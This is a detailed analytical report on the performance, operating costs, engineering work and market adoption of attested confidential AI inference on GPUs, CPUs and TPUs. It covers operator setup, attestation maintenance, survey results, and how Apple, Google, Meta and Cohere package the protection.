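A host can lower its price per token by serving each user more slowly. In Asad and Grunseid's unprotected tests of Qwen3-8B, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 16 to 64 nearly tripled the GPU's output but slowed each user's answer by 27%, from 239 tokens per second to about 174. A host that accepts the slower speed can charge about a third as much per token on the same hardware, a much bigger difference than the 39% loss from protection.

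Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data that the GPU reads for each token by up to three quarters and leaves more memory for other users' caches, but it may change the quality of the answers. Longer maximum prompts need more memory per user, so a host that limits prompts to 32,000 tokens can fit more users on a GPU than one that allows 128,000.

A fair price comparison would use the same model at the same precision, with similar speed and context limits, and count prompt and output tokens separately. Even then, the attested host might charge more because its fleet is small and half-empty or because its customers are willing to pay more, or it might charge less because it is selling below cost to attract customers.

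### When a CPU is cheaper than a confidential GPU

Some services don't need a GPU. The ETH team compared the cost of producing a million tokens with Llama 2 7B on an H100 in confidential mode and on Intel processors with TDX. When requests were processed one at a time, the GPU was far faster but cost up to twice as much per token. An H100 used this way leaves most of its computing power idle, and the customer still pays for all of it.

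The CPU's cost advantage shrank as the batch grew and was gone at 128 requests. With longer prompts, it disappeared at much smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of four, the GPU went from 86% more expensive than the CPU to 10% cheaper when the prompt length doubled. Prompt processing needs a lot of computation, and the attention part of that work grows with the square of the prompt length.

The size of the CPU machine also affects the result. The ETH team assumed 128 GB of memory in every case, so the fixed cost of memory dominated the price of the smallest machines. Adding cores lowered the cost per token until throughput leveled off at about 32 cores, after which more cores raised the cost. An older generation of Intel processors, Sapphire Rapids, cost almost half as much to rent and was up to 40% slower. Even if it were 40% slower, its tokens would cost about a sixth less (0.5 / 0.6 =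 0.83).

Model size sets another limit. Llama 2 70B didn't fit in the memory attached to one processor, so the team ran it across two. TDX then added 12 to 24% overhead, partly because the processors encrypt the traffic between them. Responses also took more than 200 milliseconds per word, the team's limit for comfortable reading.

The cost comparison combines Google's spot prices with speeds the team measured on its own servers, which use Intel's Emerald Rapids processors. Customers can't rent that setup from Google, whose September 2026 list shows TDX only on Sapphire Rapids and, in preview, on Granite Rapids.

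The study also predates Google's confidential G4, which uses the RTX PRO 6000. The ETH team pointed out that customers with small jobs had no confidential GPU cheaper than the H100, and the G4 now gives them one. In May 2026, an ordinary G4 cost $0.90 an hour at spot prices, a fifth of the H100's $4.51. The RTX PRO 6000 has about half the H100's memory bandwidth, which largely determines speed with small batches, so its tokens should cost around 40% as much. If the ETH team's H100 price was similar, the G4 would be slightly cheaper than the CPU even with one request at a time, unless Google's surcharge for confidential mode is much higher on the G4 than the 10% or so it charges on the H100.

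## Operators' reports and adopter surveys

A price per GPU-hour does not include the work of the customer's own staff, and an operator who buys servers must also set them up and maintain them. Deployment guides, release notes and papers describe the steps and some of the faults and delays engineers encountered. They give few figures for staff time, so readers must infer the labor cost from the work involved.

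### From bare server to first request

Confidential mode adds requirements at nearly every layer of a GPU host below the model. NVIDIA's Kubernetes design supports only two generations of AMD processor and two of Intel, and the host must run Ubuntu 25.10 with Linux kernel 6.17 or newer. All the GPUs in a server must be in the same mode, so an operator can't keep some of them for ordinary work.

The operator prepares a host by changing BIOS settings, installing a suitable kernel and virtualization software, adding boot options and rebooting. Targon's *Intel Blackwell GPUs* lists these steps for people who rent out their own servers through Targon, a cloud platform run by Manifold Labs. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* lists them in much the same order. Oracle points to a sample script that automates the host steps, so later servers of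 the same type should take much less work than the first.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* assigns the CPU's firmware and BIOS settings to the server's manufacturer or integrator, working with whoever is responsible for platform security, and the GPU's settings to NVIDIA and the integrator. Its example setup rules out NVIDIA's two methods of sharing a GPU among several VMs, so even a small model takes up a whole GPU.

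*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps on Targon, where strangers own the servers. The platform copies a prepared Ubuntu image and encrypts its disk with a key unique to that VM. It then calculates the measurements that the boot process should produce and stores them with the key in a key broker. When the VM starts, a small program runs before the main operating system and sends the broker an attestation report. The broker releases the key only if Intel's attestation service verifies the report and the measurements match. According to NVIDIA, the GPU driver also accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready.

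Running several applications on one machine takes further engineering. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential AI, explains that an attestation report normally covers a whole Kubernetes node but not the containers that start on it later. If the key broker checked only the node, any application there could fetch another application's keys. The company had to build a separate way to identify each workload without trusting Kubernetes' control software.

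| Step | What confidential mode adds | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the host | Compatible CPU, firmware, BIOS settings and kernel | – |
| Build the VM image | Disk encryption, hardening and expected measurements | – |
| Assign the GPUs | Confidential mode on every GPU | 10–20 s to activate a B300 partition |
| Boot the VM | Memory protection and measurement of the starting state | About 18 s, against 6.5 s without protection |
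| Attest the CPU and GPU | The whole step | 1.2–8.3 s |
| Release the key and unlock the disk | The whole step | – |
| Check the model, if the service does so | A hash of the weights | 15.6 s |
| Load the model | Encrypted copies to the GPU | 8.4–287 s for GPT-OSS-120B |

The boot and model-check times come from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), which tested a platform for AI agents on an AMD server with an H100. An ordinary VM booted in about 6.5 seconds. The platform's agents started 65.2 times faster than the ordinary VM and 181.2 times faster than a confidential VM, which implies that the confidential VM took about 18 seconds. This fits earlier results cited in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), where booting took up to 231% longer with SEV-SNP and up to 394% longer with TDX. Leaner confidential VMs can boot much faster. *Reducio*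 (2026) lists times from 0.3 to 6.8 seconds, though without GPUs.

Attestation times probably varied because the verifiers ran in different places. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds with a local verifier, while the agent platform took 8.3 seconds with a service it reached over HTTPS. Caching attestation reports would remove much of that delay.

The model check should take longer for larger models. If the 15.6-second check was for the 8-billion-parameter model in the paper's other tests, which is about 8.5 GB, hashing ran at roughly 0.55 GB/s. At that speed, hashing GPT-OSS-120B would take almost two minutes, unless the service hashed parts of the file in parallel.

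Without the model check, the measured steps add up to about 40 to 55 seconds with the fastest loader and more than five minutes with vLLM's default loader. These totals are rough because the times come from different machines. Slower booting and attestation account for about 13 to 20 seconds of each total.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports a rare measurement of a whole restart. With small models in a TDX confidential VM, the service was ready about 90 seconds after a reboot. Once the VM had received its key, a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 9 seconds to become ready, and one with 8 billion took 29 seconds. Most of the 90 seconds therefore probably passed before the key arrived, so a faster model loader would have saved little time.

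### Faults that engineers ran into

The bad GPU state that made a 2% loss look like 16% came from earlier programs that had several GPU contexts open at once. The GPU reported 100% utilization and drew more power than usual while producing fewer tokens. Asad and Grunseid treat this as a problem for benchmarks, not a limit on deployed services. But an operator who restarts programs without rebooting might encounter the same problem, and the GPU would look healthy on a utilization chart. Comparing tokens per second with a known baseline would reveal the problem.

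Yin and Wang had more trouble with the software around the GPUs. Fabric Manager, the host program that controls the NVLink switches, sometimes kept outdated records of how the server was partitioned, which caused memory errors inside the confidential VMs. A related bug prevented them from testing all eight GPUs together. On a single B300, CUDA failed to start until they disabled NVLink with a driver option. They recommend checking the state of the switches before starting each VM.

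Confidential computing makes faults harder to trace when the error appears in the customer's VM but the cause is on the host, because neither the customer nor the operator can inspect both.

NVIDIA listed other faults in August 2025. With one version of the Hopper firmware, a GPU or switch could disappear from the server after a power cycle until the operator rebooted, which a later version fixed. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, an application crashes if it uses up the message numbers available for encryption. That mode can't replace its keys while running, so NVIDIA advises restarting the confidential VM, which interrupts service unless another machine can take over.

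### Finding a slowdown without the usual tools

In confidential mode, engineers lose much of NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, as well as the GPU's performance counters. The profiler normally shows a timeline of each kernel and copy, including the gaps when the GPU sat idle, but its GPU tracing turns off in this mode. Asad and Grunseid could still trace calls from the CPU, which helped them locate the slow command path. To time individual commands, they had to put the GPU in a debug mode. Because this added overhead, they used those runs only to see where the time went and measured throughput separately.

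An engineer diagnosing a slowdown can't safely switch a live service's GPU to development mode. According to NVIDIA, a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a properly configured key broker would not release keys to it. The engineer has to reproduce the slowdown on another machine with test prompts, which may not work if the slowdown appears only under real traffic.

Without a GPU timeline, diagnosis depends more on trial and error, as with Yin and Wang's series of vLLM patches. Asad and Grunseid describe the loss of CUDA's event timer as a deliberate defense against timing attacks, but NVIDIA lists the timer in its release notes among functions it might enable in a future release.

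Ordinary debugging also becomes harder. Attestation doesn't cover commands an administrator types after a VM has started. *INTCC* (2026) explains that confidential computing frameworks therefore severely restrict access to a running VM, which conflicts with the need to observe the software. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator could otherwise open a shell inside the VM and read its data. Their platform withholds encryption keys from the administrator and disables memory dumps, which engineers often use to investigate crashes. Staff have to decide in advance what the service should log and keep users' prompts out of the logs.

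### Updates and repeated checks

Any change to the kernel, the firmware or the early boot software changes the VM's measurements. In the system Patidar and colleagues describe, the broker then withholds the key, so the disk stays encrypted and the VM doesn't start. Before installing a routine kernel patch, the operator has to calculate the new measurements and register them with the broker. Skipping this step, which an ordinary server doesn't require, would cause an outage.

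Confidential mode can also require more driver updates. NVIDIA's August 2025 release didn't support the compatibility features that normally let newer CUDA software run on an older driver. A new version of a serving program could therefore require a new driver, and the verifier would need reference values for that driver.

An operator who builds an image can record its hash, but publishing a measurement that customers can check is harder. Customers have to rebuild the software from source and get exactly the same result, which a timestamp in one file can prevent. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 projects that use TEEs. Only 27 provided both source code and a reference to compare it with. The researchers could reproduce the measurements of ten projects, three of them only with information from the developers, but not those of the other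 105 (91%).

Most of the projects came from a list of software for SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, so the percentage may not apply to confidential inference. The causes probably do, since one of them is that different teams build components separately, and an inference image also combines many parts from different suppliers. Each new release has to be reproducible, so this work recurs for as long as the operator offers the check.

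Repeated attestation is easy to automate, but it makes a machine's availability depend on other services. Targon's machines attest about every 72 minutes, and a machine must pass to count as available for new work. Each check goes through one of the network's validators, the key broker and Intel's service, so a failure at any of the three could take healthy machines out of use. NVIDIA runs a similar service, which checks evidence from both the GPU and the CPU before a VM receives any secrets.

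A local verifier reduces this dependency, but the operator has to keep its reference values current. The verifier that Schambach and colleagues used didn't recognize some of the H200's measurements, and they skipped those. Doing this in a production service would weaken the attestation check.

Moving a VM to another machine can also be difficult. Targon ties each VM to the network address from which it first passed attestation, partly to stop a server's owner from copying the disk and starting it elsewhere. If the address changes for any reason, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible and the VM's owner has to request a new one. This restriction is Targon's security policy, not a limit of TDX. Inference services can usually manage without live migration, which moves a VM while it runs, by starting a second copy of the model and sending new requests there. This requires a spare GPU, and users'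 KV caches are lost unless the service transfers them.

Newly found flaws create unplanned work. In July 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported a weakness in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encrypted connection between client and server. An attacker could make a client verify a genuine server but send its data to a compromised one. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Fixing a flaw like this can require changes to both client and server, and a changed server image needs new measurements before deployment.

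### What a cloud provider can take over

A customer who rents a confidential VM avoids most of the work on the host. The remaining work depends on how much the customer is willing to trust the provider.

| Work | How often | With a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Choose hardware and set up the host | Once per server type, with later upgrades | The provider does it |
| Assign GPUs and fix switch faults | At VM starts and after faults | The provider does it |
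| Build the image and register measurements | Once, then at each relevant update | The provider can supply a base image, but the customer still maintains the serving software |
| Set up key release | Once, with changes at updates | A managed service reduces the work |
| Attest machines | At each start and regularly afterwards | Mostly automatic |
| Diagnose slow or failing software | Whenever a problem occurs | Mostly stays with the customer |
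| Respond to security flaws | Irregularly | The provider updates the host, and the customer updates the image and clients |

The provider can spread the first two costs over thousands of servers, while a company with one server bears them in full. Hardening the image is more difficult to outsource. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* assigns this work to the model provider, even when someone else runs the hardware.

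If the cloud provider writes the image, runs the attestation verifier, and holds and releases the keys, the customer saves a lot of work but has to trust the company that confidential computing was supposed to keep out. An independent attestation service avoids part of this problem but adds another supplier.

Staffing costs fall most heavily on small operators because much of the work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of GPUs. As an illustration, if an engineer whose total cost is $200,000 a year spent a quarter of their time on images, keys and attestation, that work would cost $50,000 a year. Spread over eight GPUs that run all year, it would add about $0.71 per GPU-hour, more than Google's surcharge of $0.51. Spread over 800 GPUs, it would add less than a cent.

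### What managers name as barriers

The main survey evidence comes from IDC, a market research company, which surveyed 600 people in July 2025 (Bues, 2025, *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*). The respondents were managers or more senior staff in 15 industries, and all helped specify or develop systems that handle confidential or regulated data. The Confidential Computing Consortium sponsored the study. The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025) describes the consortium as a community dedicated to defining confidential computing and accelerating its adoption.

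Asked about their organization's "adoption stage of this technology", 18.3% of respondents said it was in production, 56.7% said they were piloting or testing it, 18.7% planned to deploy it within 24 months, and 6.3% had no plans. Bues combines the first two groups to conclude that 75% of organizations already use confidential computing, but most of that group were only piloting or testing it. Half of the sample came from finance, healthcare and government, where 21 to 37% reported production use, compared with 8% in other industries.

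IDC also asked, "What are the key challenges or risks that you see in adopting confidential computing?" Respondents could choose several answers:

| Challenge or risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Validating attestation chains of trust | 84.5% |
| Niche technology with limited proof points | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled personnel | 74.7% |
| Inconsistent cloud providers, causing lock-in | 68.2% |
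| Lack of standardization | 62.2% |
| Worse computing performance | 21.3% |
| Writing code for a specific architecture | 19.7% |
| Managing keys over their life cycle | 16.3% |
| Evaluating third-party components | 13.8% |
| Setting and enforcing enclave policies | 13.7% |
| Other | 0.2% |

Bues doesn't separate adopters from non-adopters in these results. About 38 respondents had no plans to adopt, so they could have added at most 6 percentage points to any answer's total. The table mostly reflects organizations that were testing the technology or planning to use it, and can't show why others had rejected it.

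Engineers' reports support the top answer. Confidential AI had to build its own workload identities, and Schambach and colleagues had to skip checks that their verifier couldn't perform. Yet few developers seem to do the work that lets outsiders validate a measurement. Only one of the 12 SGX developers that Wilde and colleagues interviewed prioritized reproducible builds.

Technical evidence also supports the shortage of skills. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (2025), a study of how developers use TEEs, found that some struggled with complex attestation and cryptography interfaces and took shortcuts that weakened security. The complaints about standards and lock-in match the argument in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) that hardware makers' incompatible designs have fragmented the field and forced developers to learn the details of each design.

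Managers and engineers differ more on keys and software components. Both ranked near the bottom of the survey, but they take up much of the work described in Patidar and colleagues' account and in Confidential AI's. Most respondents hadn't reached production, where a failed update or a missing key can stop a service, so they may not have encountered these problems yet.

That performance ranked low in IDC's survey is weak evidence that companies would accept the overhead of confidential GPUs. IDC asked about confidential computing in general, and Google's confidential H100 only reached general release in the month of the survey. Many respondents were probably thinking of databases and other software that runs on CPUs. A company may also not notice a throughput loss in a pilot with spare capacity.

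## Standard feature or paid extra: what AI services have done

Several large AI services have already decided how much of their traffic to protect, and their choices are better evidence of what operators will accept than managers' answers to a survey. Services use one of three arrangements:

- **Default:** every request that reaches the service's servers goes to an attested machine.
- **Selected features:** a few sensitive features use attested machines, and everything else runs on ordinary ones.
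- **Separate product:** the customer has to choose the attested version and may pay more for it.

### Apple: protection by default

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too complex for an iPhone or Mac. It began in 2024 on Apple's own chips, and in June 2026 Apple extended it to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). These servers use Intel processors with TDX, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple devices trust only server software that Apple has approved cryptographically, so users have no unprotected version to choose. Apple said the Google machines would reach the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview.

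Apple doesn't charge users per request for Private Cloud Compute, but it plans to limit their use of server-based features and charge for more access. Developers pay nothing if they belong to Apple's program for small businesses and their apps have fewer than 2 million first-time downloads, according to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*. These developers can use only Apple's own models. The context limit is 32K, and the quota belongs to each user's iCloud account, according to WWDC Notes' *Build with the new Apple Foundation Model on Private Cloud Compute*.

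Apple gives no figure for overhead, and one can't be inferred from its usage limits. Apple says it sets the limits to keep the service reliable, and AI services without confidential inference also limit usage.

### Google and Meta: protection for selected features

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) named two uses at launch: Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and transcript summaries in more languages in the Pixel's Recorder app. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) introduced a memory layer for the service. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as a plan to give assistants continuity across devices.

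Meta's Private Processing started with optional AI features in WhatsApp (Meta, *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). In May 2026, Meta began rolling out Incognito Chat, a mode that runs on the same system and doesn't save conversations (Reuters, *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*, 2026). A second feature, Side Chat, was due within months, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*. Users have to pick the private mode to get this protection for a conversation with Meta AI.

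An operator that applies confidential inference feature by feature can limit the overhead to traffic where privacy matters most. This also keeps the protected fleet small, which has drawbacks.

### Cohere, Google Cloud and specialist hosts: a separate product

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, which gives each business customer a dedicated deployment of a model. The Encrypted version adds confidential mode and attestation. An August 2026 copy of Cohere's *Model Vault Encrypted Pricing* listed it as "priced separately", but free for selected partners during the beta. On September 16, Cohere's director of serving inference said there was "no additional cost" for now (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

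The price per token can rise even when the hourly price stays the same. Cohere charges for machine time, so if protection cuts throughput by 15%, a customer who uses the machine at full capacity pays about 18% more per token. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes the slowdown as "modest" but gives no number.

Cohere can probably absorb the hardware surcharge easily. It lists the standard version of its coding model, North Mini Code, at $57.50 an hour, and the encrypted version needs one H100. Google's surcharge for a confidential H100, about $0.51 an hour, would be less than 1% of the standard version's price.

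The limited choice of models is a bigger drawback. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, every model in the encrypted version runs on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, currently only in the United States. Customers can choose small Cohere models and open models from families such as Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen, but not the large Command models available in the standard version. Cohere says it will add larger models to the encrypted version and extend it to regions in Canada and the European Union.

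Google Cloud also sells protection as a separate system. In November 2026 it introduced TPU 8tx, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes as hardware for "secure and confidential inference". Williams (2026), in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*, reports that Google is aiming it at banks, insurers and health services. Google says the protection barely reduces speed, and that latency is as little as half that of TPU 8t, a training system with the same chip. The two systems have different host processors, so the latency comparison doesn't show the effect of protection alone.

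Attested inference is the main product at specialist hosts such as Tinfoil and Phala. Their customers get this protection by default, but first have to switch from a general-purpose provider.

| Service | Arrangement | Who can use it | Models | Price | Operator's description of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Default | Apple users and small developers | Apple's own | Free within limits, with paid extra use planned | None |
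| Google Private AI Compute | Selected features | Pixel owners | Gemini | No separate charge announced | None |
| Meta Private Processing | Selected features | Users of WhatsApp and the Meta AI app | Meta AI | No separate charge announced | None |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Separate product | Business customers | Small Cohere and open models | Same as standard in September 2026 | "Modest" |
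| Google TPU 8tx | Separate product | Cloud customers | Customers' own private models | Not stated at launch | "Almost nothing" |

### The main model APIs

Most business use of the leading models goes through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and there is no sign that any of them attests ordinary API requests. For Google, the evidence is how it offers the technology. Private AI Compute serves features on Google's own phones, and cloud customers have to select the TPU 8tx system.

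Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could read what customers sent. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that Meta AI had been able to read users' conversations until the launch, "like every other major AI chatbot". Kerner describes two disputes from September 2026. OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of a famous problem, and Anthropic's customers objected to a change in how long it keeps their data. Neither dispute would make much sense if the companies couldn't read the data. A large customer might still have negotiated a private arrangement.

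### Is the overhead already low enough?

NVIDIA argues that tuned confidential inference is fast enough for general use, as do Asad and Grunseid. NVIDIA calls the overhead "minimal". Asad and Grunseid put it at 1 to 3% with the right software and attribute losses of 30 to 40% to avoidable settings. They expect most operators to give up confidentiality if it halves throughput.

Their best evidence is the paired runs on patched software, which used the same host and GPUs. Apple's decision adds a different kind of evidence, because Apple has to pay for the machines. NVIDIA presents the decision as part of "a broader shift in AI infrastructure".

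The main weakness is that the low figures come from one well-tuned server. Operators may not get the patches by default, and short answers on eight GPUs still had 14% overhead in Asad and Grunseid's tests, which didn't cover services that span several servers. Apple's example is also a poor guide for companies that sell tokens. Apple, Google and Meta all recover the cost of their protected features through devices, advertising or other business, so an overhead of a few percent doesn't appear in a price that customers can compare. A host competing on price per token could decide against offering the protection because of the same overhead.

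### Do technical limits still bind?

Yin and Wang's results support a more cautious view. They measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the faster B300. They write that "Faster GPUs shrink everything except the bridge", where the bridge is the encrypted link between CPU and GPU.

Large services also depend on techniques that confidential mode blocks or slows. Koparkar lists cache offloading and separate handling of prefill and decode among the techniques that are especially critical for agents, and both move a lot of data. Asad and Grunseid point out that GPUDirect RDMA is blocked and that transfers between servers also can't use pinned memory, which fast network transfers normally rely on.

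With protection on, Yin and Wang got 1.55 to 3.80 times as many tokens from the newer B300 as from the RTX Pro 6000, although the B300 also ran newer serving software. Its larger percentage loss therefore doesn't make it a worse purchase. Their patches recovered much of that loss, and they treat the problem as largely fixable in serving software. Transfers between servers may also matter less as more GPUs share one NVLink network. Koparkar describes spreading experts and caches across the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, and NVIDIA says confidential mode covers the whole rack.

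Apple describes its pipeline on Google's servers as capable of "operating at global scale", so the limits probably don't rule out large deployments, though they could make them expensive. Outsiders can't tell how much of the loss remains across a whole rack until NVIDIA or a customer publishes paired results at that scale.

### Do demand, supply and trust matter more than speed?

A third position is that something other than speed holds adoption back. In a Digital Journal commentary, *‘Confidential computing’ might be the fix for AI user distrust*, Wallis (2026) describes the technology as "obviously in no hurry". This is one commentator's impression, and the behavior of buyers and sellers is stronger evidence.

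Cohere charges no extra for confidential inference and considers the slowdown modest, but it offers the service in only one country and only for models that fit on one H100. Limited hardware supply may explain these restrictions, since overhead doesn't. The confidential machines that Azure and Google list have one GPU each, the H100 versions are available in few places, and Cohere tells customers to ask about capacity. But the product is new, and Cohere may expand the offering quickly once it has finished testing.

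Kerner reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the change in data retention. These companies clearly care who can read their prompts, but their responses are less encouraging for sellers of attested inference. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. Attested inference competes with running a model in-house and with not using one at all, so demand for confidentiality can grow without adding much demand for attested services. But the companies could hardly have switched to an attested version of the same models if Anthropic didn't offer one.

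Apple writes that it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attacks from outside the confidential VM. Cohere warns customers that side channels and deep physical access remain risks. Both companies still use confidential computing hardware, but such doubts have made Apple's version more expensive to build. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, requires two independent vendors' roots of trust for the most sensitive components, and publishes its software for inspection. Throughput benchmarks don't measure the cost of this work, and a small host probably couldn't afford all of it.

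Supply is the best supported of the three, but it is also the easiest to confuse with weak demand, because a cloud provider has little reason to add confidential machines that nobody has asked for.

### What falling token prices change

Tokens are getting cheaper fast. Koparkar reports that, on recorded coding-agent sessions, a Vera Rubin rack produces tokens at as little as 1/35 of the cost on a GB300 rack. If protection adds a fixed percentage to the cost of a token, the added amount might soon be too small to matter.

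Suppose a company's ordinary token bill is $10,000 a month and its supplier passes on the full cost of protection. With a throughput loss of p, protection adds bill × p / (1 − p):

| Situation | Ordinary bill | Added by a 3% loss | Added by a 15% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10,000 | $309 | $1,765 |
| Price falls 35-fold | $286 | $9 | $50 |
| Price falls 35-fold, use grows 15-fold | $4,286 | $133 | $756 |

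Agentic workloads consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to a figure Koparkar cites from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. The last row uses this figure. If use grew that much, it would cancel much of the saving.

The argument works for a buyer who weighs the extra cost against the value of the task. A law firm that would pay $100 a month to keep its documents private can't afford protection in the first row but can in the second. A seller, however, is still at the same disadvantage, because a competitor without protection gets about 3% or 18% more tokens from the same hardware. If a host spends $95 to earn $100, a 3% loss of throughput raises its costs to about $98 for the same revenue and takes more than half of its profit, whether a million tokens sell for a dollar or for three cents.

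The percentage overhead of confidential mode may rise as GPUs get faster, but access to new hardware could affect cost far more. Koparkar's 35-fold saving is the best case for one pair of systems, but even a fraction of it would far exceed that overhead. A protected service that has to stay on older GPUs while its competitors upgrade could cost several times more per token, however well its software is tuned.

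### One protected fleet or two separate ones

An operator whose customers don't all need confidential inference can run separate protected and unprotected fleets or protect every machine. Separate fleets need more spare capacity because they can't share machines. A single protected fleet needs less, but it loses some throughput on all of its traffic.

The same rule of thumb as for fleet sizes in the cloud, average demand plus two standard deviations, shows where the balance lies. Take a total demand of 68 machines, of which 4 are for confidential requests, and let p be the throughput loss:

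- two fleets: (64 + 2 × 8) + (4 + 2 × 2) / (1 − p) = 80 + 8 / (1 − p)
- one protected fleet: (68 + 2 × 8.25) / (1 − p) = 84.5 / (1 − p)

With a 3% loss, the single fleet needs about 87 machines and the two fleets need 88. With a 15% loss, the single fleet needs 99 and the two fleets need 89. The more customers want protection, the larger the loss that a single fleet can tolerate:

| Share of demand that is confidential | One fleet is smaller if the loss is below |
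|---|---|
| 6% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 15.0% |

These thresholds assume that protected and ordinary machines cost the same. An operator who rents from Google and pays a surcharge of about 10% on every machine would lose the advantage at a 6% share, even if protection had no effect on speed.

A provider that keeps two fleets but lets the protected one take ordinary requests when it has room needs only about 85 machines at a 3% loss, fewer than either of the other options. Sharing spare capacity is therefore a weak reason to protect every machine. The stronger reason is simplicity, since a single fleet has one software image to maintain and no risk of sending a confidential request to an unprotected machine.

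Companies have so far kept protected hardware separate from their other hardware. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that TPU 8tx uses AMD host processors, while TPU 8t and TPU 8i use Google's own Axion processors, probably because Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86 processors such as AMD's. If so, Google can't convert existing TPU 8t machines to TPU 8tx with a software setting. Apple's ledger likewise identifies specific Google machines as part of its fleet. NVIDIA servers are more flexible because confidential mode is a setting, so an operator can move a compatible server between the protected and ordinary fleets.

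### Who requires attestation

Apple is the clearest case of a buyer that insists on attested confidential inference. Google had to meet Apple's requirements to host Private Cloud Compute, so the two companies built an open-source host system. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla expect the work to benefit all of Google Cloud's customers. If it does, smaller customers will benefit from engineering done for Apple that they could not have commissioned themselves.

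Vendors often mention regulation, but they don't claim that any law requires attested inference. NVIDIA's benchmark post lists the HIPAA Security Rule, which covers health data in the United States, and Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as further reading. Cohere maps its product to both and describes it as "supporting" their safeguards, but tells customers to assess their own obligations. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and lets companies take the cost of implementation into account. Cheaper protection could therefore make it harder for a company handling sensitive data to justify going without it, even if the law never mentions attestation.

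An auditor or a large customer could require attestation by contract. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every response, which the customer can keep as a record of the machine that produced the response. Judging by Schambach and colleagues' timings, a new hardware check would add a second or more to each response, so Cohere presumably reuses a recent result.

Of these agent platforms, only Apple's builds attestation into the model it offers developers, and developers don't have to use that model. Under Apple's eligibility rule, a developer whose app passes 2 million first-time downloads has six months to move to "an alternative solution", and Apple doesn't say that the alternative has to be attested.
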